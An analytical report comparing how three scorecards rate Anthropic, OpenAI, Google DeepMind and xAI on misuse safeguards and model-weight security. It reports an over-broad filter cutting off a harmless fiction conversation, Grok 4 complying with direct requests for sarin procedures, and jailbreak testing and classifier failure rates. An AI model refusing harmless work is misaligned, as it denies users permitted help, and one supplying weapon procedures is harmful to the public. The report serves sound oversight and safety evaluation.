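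The July sheet had excluded model cards, but the December sheet also covered the safeguards companies had applied to their flagship models. This change would have helped a company such as OpenAI, whose safeguards for GPT-5 went beyond the examples in its framework. It would have helped Google DeepMind less, because its flagship model had not reached the weapons threshold.

Google DeepMind's survey answers probably made little difference to its score. Google DeepMind and Anthropic first answered the survey in December, but OpenAI answered it for both editions and gained as much as Anthropic.

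The new framework accounts for some of Google DeepMind's C+, but mostly because of changes on subjects other than misuse safeguards. Besides the two new areas of risk, the Future of Life Institute noted more openness towards outside bodies and wider coverage of models used inside the company. It listed no new safeguard to stop customers from using Gemini to make weapons. The C+ is therefore weak evidence that the company's misuse safeguards improved between July and December.

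### The choice of model

The December reviewers also had very little evidence about the weapons safeguards that Google DeepMind was already using, because the Future of Life Institute's staff described Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the model that had triggered the weapons warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered a warning only for cyberattacks, and the institute recorded that Google DeepMind responded with more frequent tests and faster work on mitigations.

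If the staff had assessed Deep Think, the reviewers would have read a short description of its weapons safeguards, but not the safety case or any figures on how well the safeguards worked. It is hard to guess whether the grade would have gone up or down.

The advice would probably have been different, though. The reviewers asked Anthropic and OpenAI for evidence that their safeguards work, but asked Google DeepMind instead to adapt its cyber thresholds to the volume of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every dangerous question in the virology test, but Google DeepMind had not concluded that this model needed special protection against weapons misuse, and the result isn't evidence about Deep Think.

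Choosing one flagship model per company keeps the comparison simple, but it works poorly for misuse safeguards because companies attach them to particular models. The Future of Life Institute could keep this rule but also include any other released model that had reached a warning level or threshold. In 2025, that would have meant reading one more model card for Google DeepMind.

The same rule affected how the index treated Anthropic's human trial. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In July, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic as the only company to have run such a trial on its flagship model.

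By December, Anthropic's flagship model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which it reported no human trial. The Future of Life Institute listed this among Anthropic's "areas of deterioration." It also wrote that no company had conducted human trials, but this was true only of the models it assessed for the December edition.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for not repeating the trial. It had judged that Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" than its earlier models, so its framework did not require a full assessment. It applied the ASL-3 protections anyway, and another trial would have done little to settle whether the model needed them.

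The reviewers also had a case, because groups of eight to ten people are too small to measure anything but a large effect. A bigger trial would have helped to show how close Claude was to the next threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests and comparisons with earlier models to conclude that Claude had not reached it. Even with any deduction for the missing trial, Anthropic's Risk Assessment score rose by 0.68 points.

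## How did SaferAI score the companies' safety frameworks?

SaferAI scores safety frameworks from 0% to 100%. In July 2025 Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, as TIME reported, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 53%, according to SaferAI's ratings site, as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*

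### Criteria, scale and weights

SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, is the first author of the paper behind the method. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted established practice from older hazardous industries and divided it into four parts:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers a company looks for, and how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company accepts, and how it measures whether it is within that limit.
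- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards, and the checks that they keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what the company tells outsiders.

Each part counts for a quarter of the total. The July ratings used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain the criteria and apply them to twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

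SaferAI's researchers use a checklist for each criterion and give the framework one of seven scores. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for a thorough treatment, 90% for an excellent one and 100% for an exemplary one. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it will.

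SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are. Risk treatment is worth 25% of the total. Safeguards against misuse through the company's service, which SaferAI calls deployment measures, make up 35% of one half of risk treatment, or 4.4% of the total (25% × 50% × 35%). The standards those safeguards must meet are worth another 1.7%. Protection of the model weights is also worth 4.4%, plus 1.7% for its standards, and checks that safeguards remain effective add 5%. Misuse safeguards therefore account for about 17% of the total.

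One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. SaferAI publishes the reasons for each score, the passages that support it and suggestions for improvement. Readers who disagree with a score can therefore find the specific point they dispute, which they cannot do with the confidential grades in the AI Safety Index.

### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

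SaferAI's method centers on two measurements. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a test. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. Campos and colleagues want companies to set a level for each in advance, so that when a model reaches the risk level, its safeguards must reach the control level.

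Take biological weapons as an example, with invented figures:

1. The company decides that it will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack.
2. It estimates that a model scoring 50% on a virology test would, without safeguards, raise that chance to 5% per year. A score of 50% becomes the risk level.
3. The safeguards must remove 98% of the danger, because 1 − 0.1/5 = 0.98. If the danger falls in proportion to the number of attackers who fail, the classifier must defeat 98 of every 100 attackers. That becomes the control level.
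4. A new model scores 60%, so the requirement applies. In testing, the classifier defeats only 96 of 100 skilled attackers. The remaining chance is 5% × 4%, or 0.2%, which is twice what the company accepts. It holds the model back until the classifier improves.

A standard that was adequate for one model may be too low for the next. For example, if a later model would raise the chance to 10% without safeguards, the classifier would have to stop 99 attackers in 100.

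The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody knows the chance of an attack to within a factor of ten, and hired testers may be better or worse than real attackers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that good methods may not exist yet. Companies could gain least from copying one another in risk analysis and evaluation, because their best practices combined would score only 28%.

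Anthropic's framework states both a risk level and a control level, but in words rather than numbers. The risk level is its capability threshold for weapons. To assess it, Anthropic compares what people with basic technical training could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year in both cases. The control level is that the safeguards must withstand persistent misuse. SaferAI scored this standard 50% as a description of a control level and 10% as a numerical one, giving the 10% for a remark that the safeguards might need to catch a high share of harmful requests.

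Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable level for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. xAI's 1-in-20 limit on dangerous answers seems to contradict this. SaferAI gave xAI 0% on this criterion. The checklist requires a control level that applies once a model reaches a given risk level, and xAI did not link its limit to a risk level, which may explain the score. But 0% still seems too harsh, because xAI did set a numerical limit, though a weak one.

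### The scores for misuse safeguards

The table gives the July totals, followed by scores from Stelling and colleagues' paper, which reflect later changes to two of the frameworks. The last row shows what a company could score by combining the best practices of all the companies assessed.

| Company | Total, July 2025 | Total, later | Risk treatment | Safeguards on the service | Standards for those safeguards | Protection of the weights |
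|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 41% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 38% | 40% | 43% | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 27% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 5% | 19% | 25% | 0% |
| Best practices combined | 53% | 51% | 54% | 40% | 43% | 74% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for the highest score for safeguards on the service, at 40%. Each got 50% for how precisely it defines its safeguards, which counts for 60% of the score, and 25% for advance evidence that they will be sufficient, which counts for the other 40%. Amazon scored 74% for protecting model weights, with nearly three pages on encryption and other controls. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can draw on ordinary cybersecurity to protect the weights, but have no similar tradition to draw on for misuse.

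*Anthropic* describes ASL-2, its older and weaker set of protections, in detail, but for ASL-3 it mainly gives outcomes and principles. It requires attack tests to show that the safeguards work, but only once a model needs those safeguards. SaferAI wants the evidence earlier, so that the company has less room to decide under pressure what is good enough. Anthropic promises to seek input from outside experts, but SaferAI could not tell whether this covers safeguards on the service and gave the company 10% for outside verification.

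*OpenAI* did best on standards. It says its misuse safeguards are meant to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and limit some access to people it has vetted. Its weakness is that it lists safeguards and tests only as examples, without committing to them. Outsiders may test the safeguards if OpenAI considers it necessary and good testers are available, which earned it 25% for outside verification.

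*Google DeepMind* likewise lists measures that its response "may include". It has an internal process for judging how well its safeguards work and where they fall short, but no outside party checks them, so it scored 0% for verification. It did better on standards for protecting model weights because it refers to RAND's security levels and explains why particular models need them.

xAI lists measures such as refusals and monitoring but doesn't specify which apply at which level of danger. It says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" on protecting the model weights, and SaferAI gave it 0% in that area. xAI also scored 0% for checking that its safeguards remain effective.

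If a company's score for outside verification is higher than its combined score for definition and evidence, SaferAI uses the verification score instead. A company could therefore keep the details of its classifiers private and still score well by committing to rigorous outside tests. None of the four companies had done so.

### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell after October 2024

SaferAI's first ratings used a scale from 0 to 5. Chow reported them in October 2024 in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI defined a score above 4 as strong in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. By July 2025, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had fallen, while Meta's had risen from the equivalent of 14% to 22% and xAI's from 0% to 18%.

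Part of the difference comes from the method. In 2024 SaferAI read everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. In 2025 it read only the safety frameworks and used more detailed criteria. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the narrower scope. Larger companies publish more, so counting everything would favour them. System cards vary too much in depth for a consistent comparison. Finally, a framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card may describe something the company did once. For example, the researchers gave Anthropic no credit for a 2022 paper about open-ended searches for unknown risks because they could not tell whether the company still carries out such searches.

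Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates the new version of the framework to 14 May, eight days before the launch. "That's very bad process," Campos told TIME. The new version dropped protection against the most capable insiders. TIME overstated the change by describing it as removing commitments on insider threats, since the framework still covers theft by other employees. SaferAI also marked Anthropic down for dropping a numerical safety buffer and a plan for pausing that were in the first version of its framework.

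These changes can explain only a small fall, at least under SaferAI's current weights. Anthropic's total would have been about one point higher if it had received full marks for the description of its security standard and for its handling of incidents.

Since its first framework, Google DeepMind had made its safeguards depend on the rest of the industry adopting similar ones, removed a target date for putting the framework into practice, and replaced a fixed testing schedule with "regular" tests. Full marks for test frequency would have added 1.1 points to its score.

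Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish a lot of safety research, which SaferAI stopped counting in 2025. The new method therefore probably accounts for much of the decline in both companies' scores, although only rescoring the 2024 frameworks with the 2025 criteria would settle this.

Campos gave TIME a similar explanation for Google's low score, saying that the company does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. He also called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure", but the release cannot have lowered the score, which depends only on the framework.

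The later scores show gaps in Google DeepMind's commitments on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. It got 11% in this area, against Anthropic's 49%. If Google DeepMind had matched Anthropic's governance score, its total would have been (22 + 21 + 27 + 49) / 4, or about 30%. Governance therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two companies' totals, while their scores for safeguards on the service are identical.

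### What changed in the October 2025 update

SaferAI updated its ratings in October 2025, after xAI and Google DeepMind had replaced their frameworks. The total scores hardly changed, but some component scores changed more.

xAI's draft from February had committed the company to letting outside experts attack its safeguards. In the August version, xAI wrote only that it "may" give vetted experts or government agencies fuller versions of what it publishes. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and now wrote that it may do so. It removed the specific capability thresholds in the draft as well. On the other hand, the new version describes five concrete steps by which someone could use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI considers the best published example of its kind. xAI's score for risk identification was 5% in July, according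 to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), and 22% in the later ratings.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework is weaker than the previous version on several points that matter for misuse. The previous version listed what the company would monitor after release, including misuse incidents and further tests of its safeguards, but the new one refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company now says it may update its safety cases if necessary, where it previously said it would. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

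Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Its score for having a committee to advise management fell from 90% in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the July sheet, to 10% in the later ratings, though the councils may well meet as before. The company's total score stayed at 20%, partly because the new framework covers more kinds of risk.

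Some scores changed even though the frameworks did not. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed SaferAI's criterion as whether a company describes risk levels for "most" risks, and Anthropic and OpenAI each got 90%. In the later paper, the criterion requires this for "all" risks, and both got 50% for the same frameworks. Google DeepMind, which had a new framework, fell from 90% to 25%. If the stricter wording lowered its score by the same 40 points, only about 25 of the 65 lost points came from the new framework. The Institute's July figures differ by a point or two from the totals SaferAI published that month, so SaferAI may have changed the criterion before publication. Either way, small score changes between editions are not good evidence that a framework got better or worse.

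### Should anyone grade a document?

One objection to SaferAI's ratings is that they grade a document, which cannot stop anyone from making a weapon. A company with a vague framework will score badly even if its classifiers are excellent, and one with strong written commitments will score well even if it ignores them.

SaferAI gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 40% each for deployment safeguards, although of the three, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published test results for their safeguards against weapons misuse by August 2025. The scores did not reflect this difference because the results were not in the companies' frameworks.

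G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third of the twelve companies with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Nothing suggests that SaferAI inflated the score, but G42 probably had a better idea of what SaferAI was looking for. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies without the most advanced models may be able to promise more because they face less pressure to carry out their promises.

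SaferAI acknowledges that it checks whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good, so a company could set a capability threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. It also acknowledges that companies may do more than they promise, or less, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card.

SaferAI argues that companies should put their safety practices in writing. Without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell a company with strong private safeguards from one with none, and a published commitment at least gives them something to check. It may also expose the company to legal liability, which SaferAI sees as part of the purpose. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

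MIRI, a research nonprofit, goes further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, arguing that the gaps in the companies' published strategies reflect real inadequacies in their plans. Anthropic is a counterexample for misuse safeguards. Its framework is vague about ASL-3, but the company had detailed protections in place when it released Claude Opus 4. A gap in a framework is a reason to ask what safeguards the company has, but it doesn't prove they are inadequate.

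The objection is also about flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) points out that these frameworks, unlike traditional risk management, have to prepare for abilities and risks that do not exist yet. Anthropic has said it prefers the flexibility of arguing each case to tests its board approves in advance, according to the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

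Key control indicators address this well because they specify the result and leave the technique open. A company that promises to defeat 98% of attackers can still replace its classifier. But SaferAI's weights don't fully match this idea, because defining the safeguards precisely counts for 2.6% of the total score and setting the standards they must meet counts for only 1.7%. A company that commits firmly to results but keeps its methods open loses more points than it should. SaferAI could fix this by swapping the two weights.

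Stelling and colleagues write that vague and changing commitments may be appropriate if a framework is a tool for learning inside the company. Such commitments are a problem if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to them, and lawmakers increasingly treat frameworks this way. The researchers also want companies to explain changes to their frameworks. They credit Anthropic with doing so in February 2026, when it published version 3 of its framework and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

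A weakness of SaferAI's scale is that it has no criterion for how hard a framework is to change. A written promise means less if the company can withdraw it just before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic earned 50% for its policy on pausing, among the better scores on that criterion, and then changed the policy. It had also rewritten its security standard eight days before the standard would have applied to a new model.

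## What did AI Lab Watch conclude about misuse prevention?

Stein-Perlman's last scores for misuse prevention were 14% for Anthropic, 9% for OpenAI, 4% for Google DeepMind and 1% for xAI. He stopped maintaining the scorecard in September 2025, a few weeks after the last of the four disclosures. His written verdicts are much more favorable to Anthropic and OpenAI than these scores, and he told readers he endorsed the verdicts more than the scores.

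### How the scorecard works

Stein-Perlman lists actions that AI companies could take to reduce extreme risks, collects public information about whether they take them, and scores each company out of 100%. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025, with seven categories of criteria. He weights the criteria and categories by how much they currently matter for safety and how much the available evidence reveals about a company. Readers can click on a score to see the details behind it.

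The table gives the scores AI Lab Watch showed on 13 July 2025. For misuse prevention, it also gives the final score, after the arrow.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 32% | 29% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 37% | 56% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% → 14% | 5% → 9% | 4% → 4% | 0% → 1% |
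| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 32% | 13% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| Total, July | 100% | 27% | 17% | 21% | 3% |

(Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working against them.)

Under AI Lab Watch's standard for misuse prevention, a company should prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse through its API once its models could enable catastrophic harm. This category excludes theft of the model weights. The security category covers theft, but its standard is far higher than the one in the 2025 disclosures. By the time AI greatly speeds up research, a company should be able to protect its weights and code even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. Stein-Perlman used his posts, rather than the scorecard, to answer whether a criminal gang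 could steal today's weights.

Misuse prevention adds little to the totals. In July, Anthropic scored 12% in this category, which carries 12% of the weight, so it contributed 1.4 points to the company's total of 27%. Risk assessment and safety research together contributed 21 points. Full marks for misuse prevention would have raised Anthropic's total to about 38%.

Most of the score changes after July are consistent with what the companies disclosed. OpenAI gained four points after it published its cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and xAI gained one after it announced its filters. Google DeepMind gained no points from its card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Anthropic's two-point gain is harder to explain, because it had described its ASL-3 protections four days before the rebuilt scorecard launched.

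### AI Safety Claims and the argument of June 2025

In *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025), Stein-Perlman announced the new scorecard and AI Safety Claims, a site where he checks companies' evidence. At first the site covered only tests for dangerous capabilities. He planned to add safeguards because one company had just begun to rely on them to argue that its model was safe. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), he called the site almost the only analysis of its kind.

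For each claim, AI Lab Watch looks for the reasoning that connects the test results to the conclusion. If a company reported that a model scored 60% on a biology test and was therefore safe to release, AI Lab Watch would check how experts score on the same test, what score the company would have considered dangerous, and whether the testers made sure the model performed as well as it could.

AI Lab Watch published its main findings on 9 June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all released evaluation results but usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety. The problem was worst for biological weapons and hacking.

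OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. It reported that its o3 model did well on one of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not say how it had concluded that o3 was still below the threshold, or what result would have changed its mind.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. The company's conclusion seemed to depend on open-ended tests, in which the model did not consistently help with every difficult step. It did not publish the details of those tests.

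Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. Stein-Perlman called at least two of the thresholds absurd. Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

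His other complaint was that the companies underestimated what their models could do because they tested them badly. A model may score low because testers withheld a useful tool, allowed only one attempt, or let it stop early, all of which a real user can fix. On part of a set of AI research tasks, one version of Claude scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, though METR had already got 0.51 from it. Google DeepMind raised its own result on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Other researchers repeated Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised one score from 5% to 100%.

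These gaps are large, but Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked them, and none comes from a biology test. They show that a company can badly underestimate a model, but not that any company did so for biological weapons.

Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing explanations has better support. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the same kind of reports. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that models quickly reach the top of such benchmarks and that it is uncertain what this implies about the risk of an attack. It still considered Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3. This is consistent with his argument, because developers have reason to take precautions when tests cannot rule out a danger.

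One reader defended the companies' high thresholds in a comment on the June post. The reader argued that real work requires long-term memory and continual learning, which the tests do not measure, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use to an attacker. This argument may well be right, but it supports the companies' conclusions and not their reports, since the companies could have made it themselves. The same reader could not see why Anthropic had cleared one model and not the other.

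A few weeks later, Stein-Perlman had another example in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. His post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025) reports that it did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as possibly dangerous after clearing o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. An outsider with only the test results could not have guessed which of the two needed the stronger safeguards.

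### The August verdicts on misuse through the service

The table summarizes Stein-Perlman's conclusions about the four developers' safeguards in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (27 August). SL2 is the second of RAND's five security levels.

| Developer | Misuse through the service | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan and decent evidence, but no full safety case | Adequate if the claim is true; the exception for insiders is dubious |
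| OpenAI | The same, with somewhat less behind it | Nothing of substance published; probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | SL2 claim believable, but SL2 is too low |
| xAI | Dubious claims | Very implausible claim |

#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had each outlined a sensible plan based on classifiers and given decent evidence that their safeguards were "pretty robust", but he did not think that either had made a complete and valid safety case. He also raised a doubt that robustness tests cannot settle, writing that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate when switched on but that it was unclear whether they were on all the time. He did not name the companies, though only Anthropic and OpenAI fit the description.

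He had examined OpenAI's evidence more closely in July, when he called the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent "moderately robust". Training the model to refuse had prevented bad answers to 88% of the prompts in one test set and 97% in another, and the monitor had caught 84% of the dangerous material in a third set. If the training missed 12% of dangerous requests and the monitor missed 16% of the resulting answers, about 2% would get through (0.12 × 0.16), assuming the two layers failed independently.

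Someone with a universal jailbreak would do much better than that. Stein-Perlman therefore thought the weakest assumption in OpenAI's case was that users could not persistently jailbreak the product. He also doubted that bans would work, since a user can open several accounts. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that outside testers had found, but he could not tell from this how hard it would be to find new ones.

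He did not weigh the burden the safeguards placed on ordinary users. In a comment on the August post, a reader described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer stopped in the middle of a sentence about biological monitoring, and the chat closed. The reader suspected that the biology filter was responsible. One anecdote can't show how often this happens. But a developer can always make a classifier catch more attacks by letting it block more harmless conversations, so a verdict on robustness is incomplete without the false alarm rate.

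#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing for outsiders to judge. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the company also used classifiers, but its report did not specify that they blocked bad answers, let alone how well. This criticism is about disclosure, since outsiders could not have known whether Google DeepMind's safeguards were as good as Anthropic's.

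#### xAI

Stein-Perlman could check xAI's claims against Grok 4 itself. He wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that the model had no meaningful guardrails when it came out in July. About a week after xAI announced its filters on 20 August, the model still complied with direct requests for detailed procedures for making sarin, but by early September it no longer did. Quick tests suggested that xAI was now filtering certain words and that the model sometimes refused requests it recognized as harmful.

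In August he acknowledged that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose and that they might still be effective. In September he wrote that xAI's safeguards seemed "meaningless in practice." He had tried only a few prompts, and a model that complies with a request for sarin instructions has not necessarily given instructions that work. Still, xAI had said its filters covered chemical weapons, and direct requests are the easiest to block.

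AI Lab Watch suspected that xAI had tested Grok on unrealistic questions, such as ones that openly state a wish to do harm. xAI's answer rates were near zero except on AgentHarm, another benchmark of harmful requests, where Grok 4 answered 14%. xAI did not mention having anyone attack the safeguards, and it seemed to have no plan for detecting and responding to misuse.

AI Lab Watch considered xAI's limit of 1 dangerous answer in 20 "on the right track" but ineffective. xAI did not specify whether the limit applied when users tried jailbreaks. Even if it did, a low average on a fixed list of questions provides little reassurance if one reliable jailbreak exists. AI Lab Watch wanted xAI to publish the results of adversarial testing, or at least to say exactly what the filters should block so that outsiders could check.

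### The August verdicts on theft of the weights

Stein-Perlman was much harsher about security. He thought that the models of summer 2025 needed SL3, one level above what Google DeepMind claimed. A terrorist group could get the weights from criminals who stole them and then sold them, published them or stored them carelessly. He observed that the companies avoided discussing this possibility. Real assurance would require SL5, the highest level, but he did not think that even a safety-minded company should adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure it to hurry.

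He considered Anthropic's security adequate if its claim was true, but he objected to the exception for employees who have, or can request, the relevant access. Many employees probably fall under it, and an outside attacker can often hack an employee's account, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its employees is also vulnerable to many outsiders. He presumed that Anthropic added the exception because the company could not meet the old standard.

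The argument about hacked employees is strong, though Anthropic's two-person approval and limits on outgoing data would still hinder a thief with one stolen account. The explanation for the change of standard is a guess about Anthropic's motives.

OpenAI said only that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and did not explicitly say that it met its own security standard for "High" models. Stein-Perlman guessed that it was slightly above SL2.

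He found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 "totally credible", although the company gave no evidence for it. The claim was the most modest of the four, and he believed it more readily than the others.

Stein-Perlman argued that few technology companies are as secure against non-state attackers as xAI claimed to be, and that even Google does not claim that level of security. On the day xAI made the claim, news reports revealed that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. The following week its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Neither incident involved the model weights, but an outsider might hack the account of an engineer who is able to take all the code. xAI could have let an auditor comment publicly on its security, or released redacted results of a simulated break-in.

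### Why does "decent evidence" earn only 14%?

The score and the verdict differ partly because they cover different things. In August, Stein-Perlman was judging the safeguards on recent models. For the scorecard, he asks whether a company is prepared for models that can enable catastrophic harm, and he believes that almost all the risk comes from more powerful future models.

This explanation only partly justifies the score. He also expected safeguards on the service to keep the same basic approach of using classifiers to block bad answers, and thought developers largely know how to prevent this kind of misuse. If the problem is fairly easy and Anthropic already had a decent version of the right solution, 14% looks too low.

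The rest of the explanation is probably that AI Lab Watch scores companies with a checklist. A company earns points for each action it has publicly shown it takes, so it can do the most important thing on the list and still miss most of the points. Anthropic had not published a full safety case or shown that its safeguards were always on, and Stein-Perlman's criticisms suggest he would want both before giving high marks.

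Stein-Perlman (2025) was open about the weakness of the numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which launched the rebuilt scorecard, he said he mostly saw it as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information and that he knew of no better design. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the site, added that the numbers help readers find where companies differ most. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

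The order of the misuse scores matches the written verdicts, with Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but the gaps between the scores mean much less. OpenAI had decent evidence and Google DeepMind had almost none, yet OpenAI scored only five points higher. A visitor who saw only the table would conclude that all four companies had done almost nothing about misuse, which Stein-Perlman did not believe about Anthropic or OpenAI.

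### The judgment of one person

Working alone, Stein-Perlman could react quickly and notice small changes. xAI's first version of the Grok 4 card included a paragraph on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models did. On 21 or 22 August, xAI removed the paragraph and every other mention of the institute without announcing the change or updating the card's date of 20 August. Stein-Perlman noticed the change and published the deleted text, but he did not know why xAI had removed it.

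He also found that xAI had violated its new safety framework when it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. The Information reported his finding the same week California's governor signed SB 53, which allows fines for such violations.

A single reader also applies one standard to every company, and he publishes his reasons, so others can argue with them. He marks many of his guesses as guesses. When he criticized how Anthropic counted attempts on a programming test, he mentioned that a reasonable person at the company disagreed and that he could not yet state that person's view well.

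Several people suggested changes to his drafts, but nobody else scored the companies, so no other grader's mark would offset his if he misread a card or was too hard on a company. He wrote that xAI had not replied to his post about its framework and that he had heard no disagreement. This is weak evidence that he was right, because a company has little to gain from arguing with a critic who calls its work dreadful.

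His priorities also shape the results. He gives misuse prevention a weight of only 12% because he considers misuse through the service a relatively small problem. He thinks other risks, such as models with aims of their own and theft of the weights, are larger and harder to address. A developer also only needs to avoid giving attackers more help than they could already get from models that are freely available, poorly protected or stolen. He expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering the models widely.

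The last of these reasons is the least convincing for biological weapons. Fraud and hacking with AI may grow gradually and give plenty of warning, but the first successful biological attack could itself be a catastrophe. A reader who expects less warning than Stein-Perlman did should give misuse prevention more weight. That reader could still use his evidence, because AI Lab Watch published category scores and reasons as well as a total.

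The greatest weakness of a one-person project is that it ends when that person stops. According to the notice on the site, Stein-Perlman may return or hand it to someone else. Reletter's directory entry for *AI Lab Watch* dates the last issue of his newsletter, on the companies' lobbying, to September 2025 and lists nothing for the following nine months. He graded the four developers' safeguards within weeks of their first appearance but did not score later models.

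## Where did the three scorecards agree and disagree?

On the measures closest to misuse, all three scorecards ranked four developers in the same order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI. The gaps between the developers' scores differed greatly by scorecard. The table also includes Meta, whose rank varies.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
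| AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks, December 2025 (an A is 4.0) | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| SaferAI, total, July 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| AI Lab Watch, misuse prevention, September 2025 | 14% | 9% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Only the AI Lab Watch row covers misuse alone, and the companies rank differently on other measures. AI Lab Watch (2025) ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI in its July totals, 21% to 17%, mainly because of safety research and planning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) also scored Google DeepMind above OpenAI on Current Harms. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored OpenAI above Anthropic for identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analyzing them (28% to 21%).

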